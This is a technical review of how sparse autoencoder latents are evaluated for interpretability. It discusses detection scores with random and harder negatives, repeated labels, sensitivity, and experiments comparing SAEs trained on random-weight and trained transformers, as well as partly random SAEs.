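$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12(0.95 + 0.983) \approx 0.97.$$

Now draw the non-firing passages only from LaTeX. The scorer says yes to 95 per cent of them, so it is right about only 5 per cent, and

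$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.50.$$

The description predicts no better than chance which LaTeX passages activate the latent. Only a tenth of the texts that fit the description activate the latent.

The first score is high because LaTeX is rare. Let $s$ be the share of contexts that fit the label, $q$ the share of those on which the latent fires, and $r$ the share of them that the scorer flags. With random negatives,

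$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\left(r + 1 - r\,\frac{s(1-q)}{1 - sq}\right).$$

For small $s$, this is close to $(1 + r)/2$, whatever $q$ is. The score would be 0.975 if the latent fired on all LaTeX passages, and 0.966 if it fired on only one in a hundred of them. Detection with random negatives therefore hardly measures the share of a topic's passages on which the latent fires.

SAEBench has the same problem because it uses only ten random windows per latent. If 2 per cent of windows are LaTeX, about four tests in five have no LaTeX in their random windows. Tests rarely use text in its natural proportions, but a simulation score on such text would reveal the problem, because only a tenth of the predicted firings would be real and the correlation would be about $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.31$.

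Splitting the same kind of text among more latents does not change the score. Ten latents could each fire on a different tenth of LaTeX, get the same label and score 0.97 each. An average over the dictionary would count all ten as interpretable, although no reader could tell from the label which one will fire on a given page.

### What harder negatives do to the scores

Several studies have replaced random negatives with harder ones. Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, chose non-firing sentences similar to those on which the latent fires. They found that these sentences refute overly broad descriptions more effectively than random ones. But random negatives are still used, for example in the detection test of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*.

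Delisle and Tan's data show how much the choice can matter. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of eight language models and randomly sampled 100 active latents from each. One language model described each latent, and a second used the description to judge which excerpts activated it. Each latent had up to 50 firing excerpts and 50 random non-firing ones. In the harder test, the non-firing excerpts came from places where another latent with a similar decoder direction fired. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives selected scores, with Qwen2.5-32B writing the descriptions and Mistral Small judging the excerpts.

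| Language model | Random negatives | Harder negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

Scores fell for all eight models, both in the original arrangement and when the explainer and scorer swapped roles. On average, the descriptions lost 39 per cent of their lead over chance in the first arrangement and 30 per cent in the second. They still scored well above 0.5, so most were more informative than "LaTeX" in the example. The test was also easier than the one in the example, because an excerpt that activates a similar latent may not fit the description at all.

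The harder test also nearly eliminates the gap between the two models' SAEs. With random negatives, latents from Gemma-2-9B score higher than those from GPT-2, by 0.080 in one arrangement and 0.063 in the other. With harder negatives, the difference is less than 0.005 in both. Descriptions of the larger model's latents may capture the general topic better without being more useful for predicting where within it the latent fires.

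### Many latents with one label

Latents that share a topic should often have the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted repeated labels among 722 latents of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82 per cent of them shared a label with at least one other latent. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents. On average, knowing a latent's label narrows it down to the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates.

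Judging by the researchers' notes, some of these latents seem to divide up their topic by context. For latents labelled "plural nouns", the researchers mention algebra, scientific writing, code and particular positions in the sentence. These details could distinguish the latents, but a short label leaves them out.

This collection probably exaggerates the problem. McCann notes that many of the Gemma latents come from the same conceptual area, so repeated labels are to be expected. The "plural nouns" latents also come from 18 layers across the two models. McCann treats latents in different layers as distinct parts of the mechanism, but the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. If a property persists, latents in several layers can respond to it, and the same label may be right for all of them.

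As a remedy, McCann proposes a discrimination score but does not report results for it. The method pairs each latent with others that fire on much the same text. The scorer then compares a passage on which only the first latent fires with one on which only the other fires. If the description is equally true of both, the score is close to 0.5. In the LaTeX example, this rule would not select the other nine latents, because the ten never fire on the same passages. Finding them would require another criterion, such as similar decoder directions or similar text.

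### Whether a latent fires on everything its label covers

Hard negatives test whether a description is too broad for its latent. Another way to test this is to measure how often the latent fires on texts that fit the description, as Huang and colleagues did for neurons.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* addresses a similar question without using a description. For each latent, GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 activating passages and writes ten new ones like them. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. When the generator also received the automated descriptions in early trials, its passages activated the latents less often. The study attributes this to descriptions that are too general, as one would expect if a latent that responds to only a small part of LaTeX is labeled "LaTeX".

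The main test used a *Gemma Scope* SAE with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 sampled latents with automated scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of their new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and the automated score was only 0.24.

To check whether the generated passages were poor imitations, annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with real activating examples. They rated 79 per cent of the failures as indistinguishable from the examples, against 83 per cent for other real activating passages. Only one failure seemed unrelated.

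About 94 per cent of the high-scoring latents fired on more than half of their new passages, so latents as extreme as the LaTeX one seem uncommon in this sample. However, the study dropped latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped firing when their examples were shortened. For *Gemma Scope* SAEs of this size, these filters removed up to 79 per cent of latents, and the study acknowledges that they may favour simpler ones. Single-token latents should pass these filters easily if the token is common enough, and they should also be very sensitive, because the generator can reuse the word.

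Latents in larger SAEs were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million, and the same trend appeared in seven SAE designs. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. If an SAE has a latent for mathematics and another for algebra, it can activate one fewer latent on algebra by using only the algebra latent. The mathematics latent then fires on all mathematics except algebra, but its activating examples still suggest the label "mathematics".

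In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases instead of new passages. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether a latent that fired on a text still fired when the text was reworded. For relatively rare latents, which fired on 0.5 to 5 per cent of activation vectors, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of latents allowed to fire rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made little difference. Latents near the cutoff were the most likely to drop out, since a small change in wording can push them below other latents.

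The two studies disagree about the effect of sparsity. *Gemma Scope* reports higher sensitivity for SAEs with more active latents. The choice of examples may explain part of the disagreement, since the *Gemma Scope* test mostly started from a latent's strongest activations, while the paraphrase test also counted weak ones close to the cutoff. The studies also used different SAEs and language models.

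Low sensitivity to paraphrases is a problem only if the label describes the latent as responding to meaning. A latent for "told" should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces the word with "informed", and Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some latents rightly respond to wording.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests claims about latents that seem to detect reasoning by looking for texts on which those claims are most likely to fail, rather than scoring random passages. Experiments first insert tokens to find latents triggered by particular words. A language model then writes two kinds of counterexample: texts that contain no reasoning but are meant to activate the latent, and paraphrases of a reasoning passage that are meant to stop it from firing. The target model processes each candidate to check whether the latent behaves as predicted.

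### Regularities that the network also uses

One defense of the scores is that a language model has to learn regularities in text. The current token and the topic are among the most useful clues to the next token. "York" is much more likely after "New", and a backslash is much more likely in a LaTeX document. A latent that activates on a particular word or topic may therefore play an important part in the model's computation, and it would be wrong to dismiss it as an artefact of the data.

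Some latents in McCann's collection reflect number agreement, a regularity of English that helps a model predict text. Some of those labelled "plural nouns" are annotated as predicting "are" or "were", and others have labels such as "promotes plural verbs". The latents that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in different fields also reflect regularities in text.

None of this makes the score more informative about the latent's role, because the score would stay the same if later layers stopped using the latent. Even if later layers use a latent for "told", it may not reflect anything the model learned, because the embedding alone is enough to identify the word.

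The latent that fires on a tenth of LaTeX could also be useful for changing the model's output. Which tenth it fires on is arbitrary, but its decoder direction might be close to the direction that separates LaTeX from other text. Increasing the latent's activation would then make LaTeX commands more likely in any text. "LaTeX" would be a good description of the latent's effect on the output, though not of when it fires. A detection test with random negatives would still give the description 0.97, but that score would not measure that effect.

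Heap and colleagues also consider the reply that even a random network computes something, because it preserves or amplifies the sparse structure of its input. An SAE trained on such a network might describe that computation faithfully. But a network can perform this computation before any training, so a faithful description of it does not show what training added.

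## What happens when the network is random

Researchers can test how much an automated score depends on training the network by giving the network random weights instead. They run ordinary text through it, train an SAE on its activations and score the latents in the usual way. The text still has its common words and topics, and the network still has attention, MLPs and a residual stream, but its weights contain nothing learned. If the latents still score well, a high score doesn't require a trained network.

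### The logic of the comparison

Statisticians call a random network used for comparison a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. It produced this false result because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

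Many methods for interpreting neural networks also give plausible results on random networks. In easy cases, correcting for chance removes these results. In harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. High scores for random networks are a harder case because the scorer really does predict where the latents fire, so correcting for chance won't lower the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. For example, they may show that a classifier can read a concept from a network's activations, then conclude that the network computes the concept. In the paper's demonstration, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a BERT model with random weights.

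Full randomisation is only one null model. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, which tests whether the learning in that block matters, or randomise everything except the trained embeddings, which shows how much the embeddings provide on their own. A partly trained network can show when in training a property appears.

### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the new MLP activations. Many of the latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad categories such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not make much sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does on its own.

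However, the shuffled model's latents had the higher median simulation score, according to the paper's appendix. To find out why, Bricken and colleagues took 20 examples from the top of each latent's activation range and called the latent single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all of them. The shuffled model had more single-token latents than the trained one, and they activated more consistently on their one token, even among their weakest activations. This made it very easy for them to score well. Among the remaining latents, those of the trained model scored higher, while those of the shuffled model scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

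A made-up example shows how such a mixture can mislead. Suppose that every single-token latent scores 0.95 in both models, that the other latents score 0.80 in the trained model and 0.50 in the random one, and that the groups have these sizes:

| | Single-token latents | Other latents | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Random | 80% | 20% | 0.86 | 0.95 |

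The means are equal and the median favours the random model, although no group of latents scores higher there than in the trained model.

The human ratings favoured the trained model. The shuffled model's latents formed two clusters, one at 0, along with most neurons, and one between 0 and the trained model's latents. Part of the difference comes from the rating scale, which gives three of its 14 points for the next tokens that a latent promotes. Latents with random output weights can't earn those points, so even one that fires perfectly on "span" could get at most about 11. Bricken and colleagues regard anything above 8 as quite interpretable, so a rater who judged only where latents fire might have rated the shuffled model's single-token latents as highly as the automated scorer did.

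Heap and colleagues describe this experiment differently. They say the automated scores distinguished effectively between random and trained one-layer models, and that this resembles their own finding of a wider gap in small models. According to the original appendix, that description is true only of latents that are not single-token, not of the scores as a whole. This also affects conclusions about model size, because the one-layer model is smaller than any that Heap and colleagues tested, yet its median gap was in the opposite direction.

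### Random versions of the Pythia models

The largest test of this kind is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., ICLR 2026). Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
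| Randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random |
| Randomised throughout | random | random |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Control | a new random vector at every token | trained |

Heap and colleagues made the two randomised versions by drawing each matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. The step-0 version uses the Pythia models' initial weights, which can be much smaller or larger than the trained ones. In the control, the same word gets a different vector each time it occurs, so the network receives no consistent information about the text.

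Each TopK SAE was trained on the residual stream over 100 million tokens of text, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions for 100 latents sampled from each SAE. The main measure was fuzzing, reported as AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) instead of accuracy.

For Pythia-6.9B, the score curves of the trained model and its three random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. For Pythia-70M, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained model, and this gap was smaller in larger models. Detection gave similar results. In the three smaller models, scores generally fell with depth.

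Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suspect this happened because the SAEs grew along with the models, which may have made each latent more specific. If so, the larger SAEs could also explain why the gap narrowed. When the researchers varied the SAE's size on Pythia-160M from 16 to 128 times the stream's dimensions, the versions stayed in the same order. This suggests that SAE size alone doesn't close the gap, at least in that model.

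Other common measures of SAE quality, such as the share of variance explained, were also more similar between the trained and random versions than between either and the control. The automated score was sometimes less sensitive than these measures. On Pythia-1B, a small SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time was much worse at reconstruction, but its automated scores were about the same. However, when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion, scores fell sharply in the later layers.

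The claim that the scores cannot distinguish the networks has two limits. With 100 latents per SAE, sampling error alone can produce a difference of about 0.03 between two averages, judging by how much scores vary among the individual latents that the paper prints, so smaller gaps at any one layer could go unnoticed. The control is also a very weak baseline because it removes all consistent information about words. Two sets of latents could both score far above it and still differ a great deal.

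### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues had expected random networks to yield simpler latents, and they tested this by measuring how widely each latent's activation is spread over the vocabulary. They take the passages that activate a latent most strongly and add up its activation on each token. If $A(v)$ is the total for token $v$, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\ln p(v), \qquad p(v) = \frac{A(v)}{\sum_{u} A(u)}.$$

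Suppose that a latent fires on "told" three times with strength 4, on "said" twice with strength 1 and on "asked" once with strength 2. The totals are 12, 2 and 2, so the shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and

$$H = 0.75 \times 0.288 + 2 \times 0.125 \times 2.079 \approx 0.74.$$

An entropy of 0.74 is about that of two equally common tokens, because $e^{0.74} \approx 2.1$. A latent that fires only on "told" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread equally over the three words has an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

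Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count firings instead of adding up activations. The shares in the example would then be 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, giving an entropy of 1.01. Adding up activations gives less weight to weak ones, so a latent can have an entropy close to 0 even though it fires faintly on many other words.

In the trained Pythia models, average entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers depended less on a single token. In the random versions, entropy generally stayed low across layers. It was consistently high in the control, where latents had no stable token to respond to.

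Heap and colleagues print the scores and entropies of 16 latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. Their entropies seem to be on a different scale from the formula, perhaps because of a division by the largest possible value, since even latents that fire on a different token in every printed example stay below 0.75. Averaging the printed values gives this table:

| Version | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
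|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Randomised throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers, the trained model's latents have much higher entropy than the random network's and, in this sample, somewhat lower scores. Each figure averages only eight latents, so the difference in scores may be chance, but it is also what we would expect if training makes latents in later layers respond to things that are harder to describe briefly.

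Heap and colleagues point out that a latent's entropy doesn't measure how abstract it is. The control has high entropy but no recognisable meaning. Entropy can also understate abstraction. A latent that fires on "the" only in texts about machine learning depends on the topic, but its entropy is 0, the same as for a latent that fires on every "the".

### What the random latents respond to

Some of the printed latents from random networks are very simple. One in layer 28 fires on the ampersand and has a perfect fuzzing score of 1.000, and one in layer 24 fires on "vegetables" and scores 0.960. Both have an entropy of 0.

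Others seem to respond to several unrelated words. One description, which scored 0.915, lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", and suggests that they "represent central or fundamental aspects". Another, which scored 0.906, lists "almost", "encouraging" and "mystery". A description that lists words can score well at fuzzing because the scorer only has to check whether the marked word is on the list. The trained model has such latents too, at least in its first layer, where one fires on fragments of words such as "install" and "intimidate".

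A few descriptions don't fit the examples printed beside them at all. One latent in layer 16 of the fully randomised model is described as "Polite expressions of gratitude", with a score of 0.946, but in all five examples it fires on the fragment "cou", as in "couple". Perhaps the latent also fires on words of thanks in other passages, or perhaps the paper has paired the wrong examples and description. Either way, someone who read only the description and the score would not know that the latent responds to "cou".

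The printed latents also include some that look different from anything in the random networks. One in layer 20 of the trained model fires on parts of surnames, as in Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie, and has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted entropy against score for their sampled latents. Latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores in the random networks, but the relation was weaker in the trained network, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores.

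### What follows from similar averages

A high score does not guarantee that a latent comes from something the network learned, because some latents in random networks also score high. This is true even if the average scores for trained and random networks are not exactly equal. The evidence is strongest from networks with random embeddings, since trained embeddings keep some of what the network learned, including which words are alike.

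Among the latents printed for Pythia-6.9B, 7 of the 16 from the trained network (44 per cent) and 23 of the 48 from the random versions (48 per cent) scored at least 0.90. A score that high is therefore no reason, by itself, to think a latent came from the trained network. Three of the 16 trained latents combined a score above 0.85 with an entropy above 0.40, and none of the 48 random ones did. The sample is far too small to set a threshold, but it suggests that the score and entropy together provide information that the score alone does not.

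The two networks have similar average scores, but their latents differ in entropy and in the kinds of words and contexts they respond to. The similar averages also don't show that the trained network's latents arose without learning. Testing that for an individual latent would require searching the SAEs of random networks for a latent that fires on the same text. The trained model's latent for "black", which scored 0.993, would probably have a counterpart there. The latent for surnames might not, because a random network has no obvious way of treating thousands of different names alike. Heap and colleagues compared the latents as groups and did not look for such counterparts.

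They claim only that average scores don't establish that SAEs find anything in trained transformers beyond what is in random ones, not that SAEs fail to do so. They also acknowledge that they tested only one family of models and used a single explainer.

### Replies from defenders of SAEs

Some SAE researchers replied that single-token latents, which are the easiest to describe, explain the whole result. On this view, Heap and colleagues found a weakness in the score rather than a problem with SAEs, and Bricken and colleagues had already reported the same effect.

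The evidence mostly supports this explanation, which fits the two groups of latents in the shuffled model and the low entropies in the random Pythia models. It is slightly too simple, because some of the random latents respond to several unrelated tokens. Even if it is entirely correct, it only explains why the average score is uninformative about learning. Anyone who reports an average as evidence of what a network has learned would still have to separate out the single-token latents, or at least also report the score of a random network.

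The same critics say that no random network would produce certain latents, such as one that fires according to a token's position in the text. If they are right, at least some latents reflect learning, which Heap and colleagues would accept. But position may be a poor example. GPT-2 adds a different vector to the token's embedding at each position. Even if these vectors were random, each position would still have its own, so a latent for the third position could arise in the same way as a latent for "span". The Pythia models have no such vectors and get information about position only through attention, so position latents might be harder to find in their random versions. Testing this would require training an SAE on a random network of the same design.

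Heap and colleagues themselves raise a more philosophical reply, which is that a random network also computes something, and an SAE may describe that computation faithfully. They also cite work by Zhong and Andreas, who trained only the embeddings of transformers, left all the other weights random, and found that the networks could still learn algorithmic tasks. Random layers can therefore be useful if other parts of the network have been trained to use them.

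If this reply is right, a high score for a random network isn't a mistake, because "fires on 'vegetables'" is a true description of that latent. But the SAE is then justified only as a description of activations, and an interpretable latent is no longer a sign of learning. The random Pythia models also differ from the networks in the Zhong and Andreas study, because nothing in the Pythia models was trained to use the random layers. They predict text very badly, with or without an SAE's reconstruction in place of their activations.

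### Whether the network adds structure of its own

A random network removes learning but keeps the text and the architecture, so comparing it with a trained network doesn't show which of the two is responsible for the scores. Heap and colleagues ran toy experiments in which the output of a random MLP looked sparse almost regardless of its input, but these don't settle the question.

Heap and colleagues built the input vectors from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. An SAE trained on these vectors recovered the 512 directions almost perfectly when the penalty on its activations was about right. They couldn't check whether an SAE recovered the correct directions from the MLP's output, because nobody knows what those directions would be after the nonlinear step, so they measured how many active latents an SAE needed to reach a given reconstruction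 quality.

This measure can't distinguish structure the MLP preserved from structure it added. If the output is easy to reconstruct with few latents, the original features may have survived, or the MLP may have created new, unrelated clusters. Only the surviving features would help an SAE find latents that match words or topics.

In the control experiment on the Pythia models, the input contained no consistent information about words, and the scores fell to chance even though the network's layers could still create sparse structure. This is some evidence that information in the input matters more for the scores than structure the layers create, and it supports the earlier point that sparsity alone doesn't produce high scores. However, the control used trained weights, and its activations were much harder for an SAE to reconstruct than those of the other versions. A cleaner test would feed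 the same kind of noise into a random network.

In a study of transformers trained on chess games, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its sparse elements, such as rare words, already have meanings. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once), need not be sparse in this way. It also depends on where several pieces stand, so it can't be read from any single move in the input. If this is right, random networks do well in language partly because individual words carry so much of a text's meaning.

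### Measures that separate trained from random networks

In 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues extended the comparison to GPT-2 and tested whether a latent reappears when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 and counted latents from two SAEs as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A latent was stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs contained a match, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. For the trained network, about 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable.

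In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Yet many of these latents still had high detection scores, with Qwen3-32B as both explainer and scorer. This result extends the finding of Heap and colleagues to a different model family, scoring method and scorer.

The size of those detection scores is hard to judge. Gerasimov and colleagues used SAEBench's method, but their appendix lists 12 test windows where the latent fires and two random windows. If that is correct, a scorer that always answers "yes" would usually get 12 of 14 right, or 0.86. Two numbers in the appendix may be swapped, but even in the usual SAEBench test, a scorer can get 0.71 without using the description.

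The instability is somewhat surprising, because if the latents of a random network each responded to one common token, every SAE should find roughly the same tokens. Perhaps an SAE groups unrelated tokens arbitrarily and another seed produces different groups, as the mixed lists of words in the random Pythia models suggest. This is only a guess, but it would fit what Gerasimov and colleagues found in the trained GPT-2. Among that model's latents with detection scores above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the descriptions alone with 88 per cent accuracy, so the wording of a description can contain information about a latent that its score doesn't.

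Stability also doesn't directly test whether a latent reflects something the network learned, because it depends heavily on the SAE's design. On the same layer of the trained GPT-2, up to 81 per cent of latents in SAEs with the older ReLU design were stable. A low percentage of stable latents is evidence about the network only when compared with the figure for another network with the same kind of SAE. A random network could also have some stable latents, for example for very common tokens.

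Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, measure something closer to computation. They train two SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output, and calculate how much each active output latent changes when each active input latent changes slightly. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. If $J_{ij}$ is the effect of input latent $j$ on output latent $i$, and $k$ latents are active on each side, training adds the penalty

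$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

to the usual reconstruction errors. The penalty encourages a pair of dictionaries in which each output latent depends on only a few input latents. With 32 active latents on each side, there are at most 1,024 such connections per token, and the aim is to make most of them close to zero.

Farnik and colleagues could make the connections between latents much sparser in trained Pythia models than in versions with random weights. The latents had about the same fuzzing scores as those of ordinary SAEs. The Jacobian depends on how the MLP computes a latent from other latents, but a description of when the latent fires does not. Farnik and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it concerns whole pairs of dictionaries. Sparse connections suggest that training has organised the MLP's computation, but a particular latent could still be one that a random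 network would also produce.

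## What happens when parts of the autoencoder are random

The opposite test keeps the trained network and makes part of the SAE random. If random directions score as well as learned ones, a high score doesn't show that the SAE has found directions the network itself uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that partly random SAEs match fully trained ones in interpretability, concept detection and causal editing. Most of these partly random SAEs could still learn a great deal, so the experiments support a narrower claim than that random features do as well as trained SAEs. Other papers, including Chanin's, cite them for the broader claim.

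### Three partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues compared the usual SAE with three restricted versions.

| Version | Encoder | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | learned | learned |
| Constrained decoder | learned | learned, but with a cosine of at least 0.8 to their random start |
| Frozen decoder | learned | random and fixed |
| Frozen encoder | random and fixed, with learned thresholds | learned |

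These SAEs were trained on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 12 and 19, and of Llama-3-8B, at layer 16. Each was trained on 500 million tokens and had 32 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, so the Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. The main comparison used SAEs with about 160 active latents per token.

For the automated score, GPT-4o mini described 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE, using up to 15 of the passages that activated each one most strongly. It then judged 100 test passages per latent. Half of them activated the latent and the other half were random, so a broad topic label can score well.

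For the BatchTopK SAE, the version with a constrained decoder averaged 0.88 and the fully trained version averaged 0.90. This gap may be noise. Judging by Chanin's repeated runs, two single runs with 200 latents each would need to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Korznikov and colleagues report results over three random seeds for their other measures, but only one run for this score.

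The frozen encoder did much worse. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, so its average was at most 0.79 and probably well below that. Korznikov and colleagues write that SAEs with frozen components are about as interpretable as fully trained ones, which their figures support for the constrained decoder but not for the frozen encoder.

### What the encoder can still learn

When the decoder is frozen, all of the encoder's weights can still be trained. Chanin's shuffling test showed that the automated score doesn't use the decoder, so a high score for such an SAE is unsurprising.

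A latent can learn a sensible firing pattern even if its decoder direction is random. Suppose the direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the network's direction for legal text, and a smaller cosine with the direction for anything else in the data. Adding a little of this direction on legal text reduces the reconstruction error by up to 0.25 per cent of the legal component's squared length. This tiny gain can be enough to train the encoder to fire on legal text. The description "legal text" would then correctly describe when the latent fires, even though the decoder direction has almost nothing to do with how the network represents legal text.

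Korznikov and colleagues similarly suggest that the encoder learns to select useful items from a large random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed it. If they are right, the frozen-decoder result is good evidence that we can infer little about decoder directions from a high score, but it isn't evidence that latents firing at random would score well.

When the encoder is frozen at random values, each latent fires if the activation vector lies far enough along a random direction, and training sets only the threshold. With 160 of 73,728 latents active at a time, the average latent fires on about 0.2 per cent of tokens, those furthest along its direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences at the end of a random direction often share a topic, so it makes sense that some of these latents have good descriptions. A useless description would almost never score 0.7 on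 100 passages by luck. But a single latent that scores 0.7 could easily come from a random encoder, even though trained encoders score much higher on average.

### How random a cosine of 0.8 is

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it allows each decoder direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random start and $f$ is a feature direction at right angles to it, the decoder can learn

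$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which has length 1, a cosine of 0.8 with $r$ and a cosine of 0.6 with $f$. Unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. The constrained decoder can therefore align with a feature about 29 times as closely as a random direction typically does.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the constraint makes it practically impossible to find features. Under it, the chance that any of $m$ random starts lies close enough to an arbitrary feature for a latent to reach it exactly is at most

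$$m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\tau$ is the minimum cosine. For Gemma this is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the SAE must be succeeding through vanishingly small adjustments to random directions. But the bound only rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature. It doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.6.

Their results show how much difference a small rotation can make. They also trained BatchTopK SAEs with tighter constraints. The last row of the table adds the frozen decoder with the same kind of random initialization.

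| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that causal editing suffers little as the constraint tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But the learned part of the decoder matters a great deal even when it is smaller than the random part. Relaxing the constraint from 1 to 0.95, which lets each direction turn by up to 18 degrees, raises the variance explained from 43 to 69 per cent and recovers most of the causal-editing score.

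They chose the constraint because ordinary SAEs also seem to stay near their random initialization early in training. After 5 per cent of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. Karvonen and colleagues found that many SAEBench measures reached most of their final level in the first tenth of training. The constrained decoder may therefore be more like an SAE stopped early than a random one.

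Other evidence is more favourable to Korznikov and colleagues. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares decoders trained from different seeds with limited compute. Reconstruction could appear to have converged while the decoders were still within 1.5 per cent of the similarity expected of random dictionaries. If two latents had each turned 37 degrees towards the same feature, their cosine would be about 0.36, far above the random level. Those SAEs, at least, reconstructed well even though a second training run would not find the same decoder directions.

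### Whether the partly random SAEs match

The abstract compares partly random SAEs with fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing picks the latent most strongly associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and tests how well a classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone. Here are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with the type of random start that the main experiments used for each version.

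| Measure | Fully trained | Constrained decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The abstract's 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and its 0.73 from the constrained one. No single version comes close on every measure. The constrained decoder is well behind on probing, especially with five latents, and the frozen decoder is far behind on causal editing.

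Guessing, which scores 0.5, is also too weak a baseline for probing. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer by probing the residual stream's coordinates without an SAE. The constrained decoder and the frozen encoder score about the same. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that a large dictionary can inflate probing scores, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any given concept by chance.

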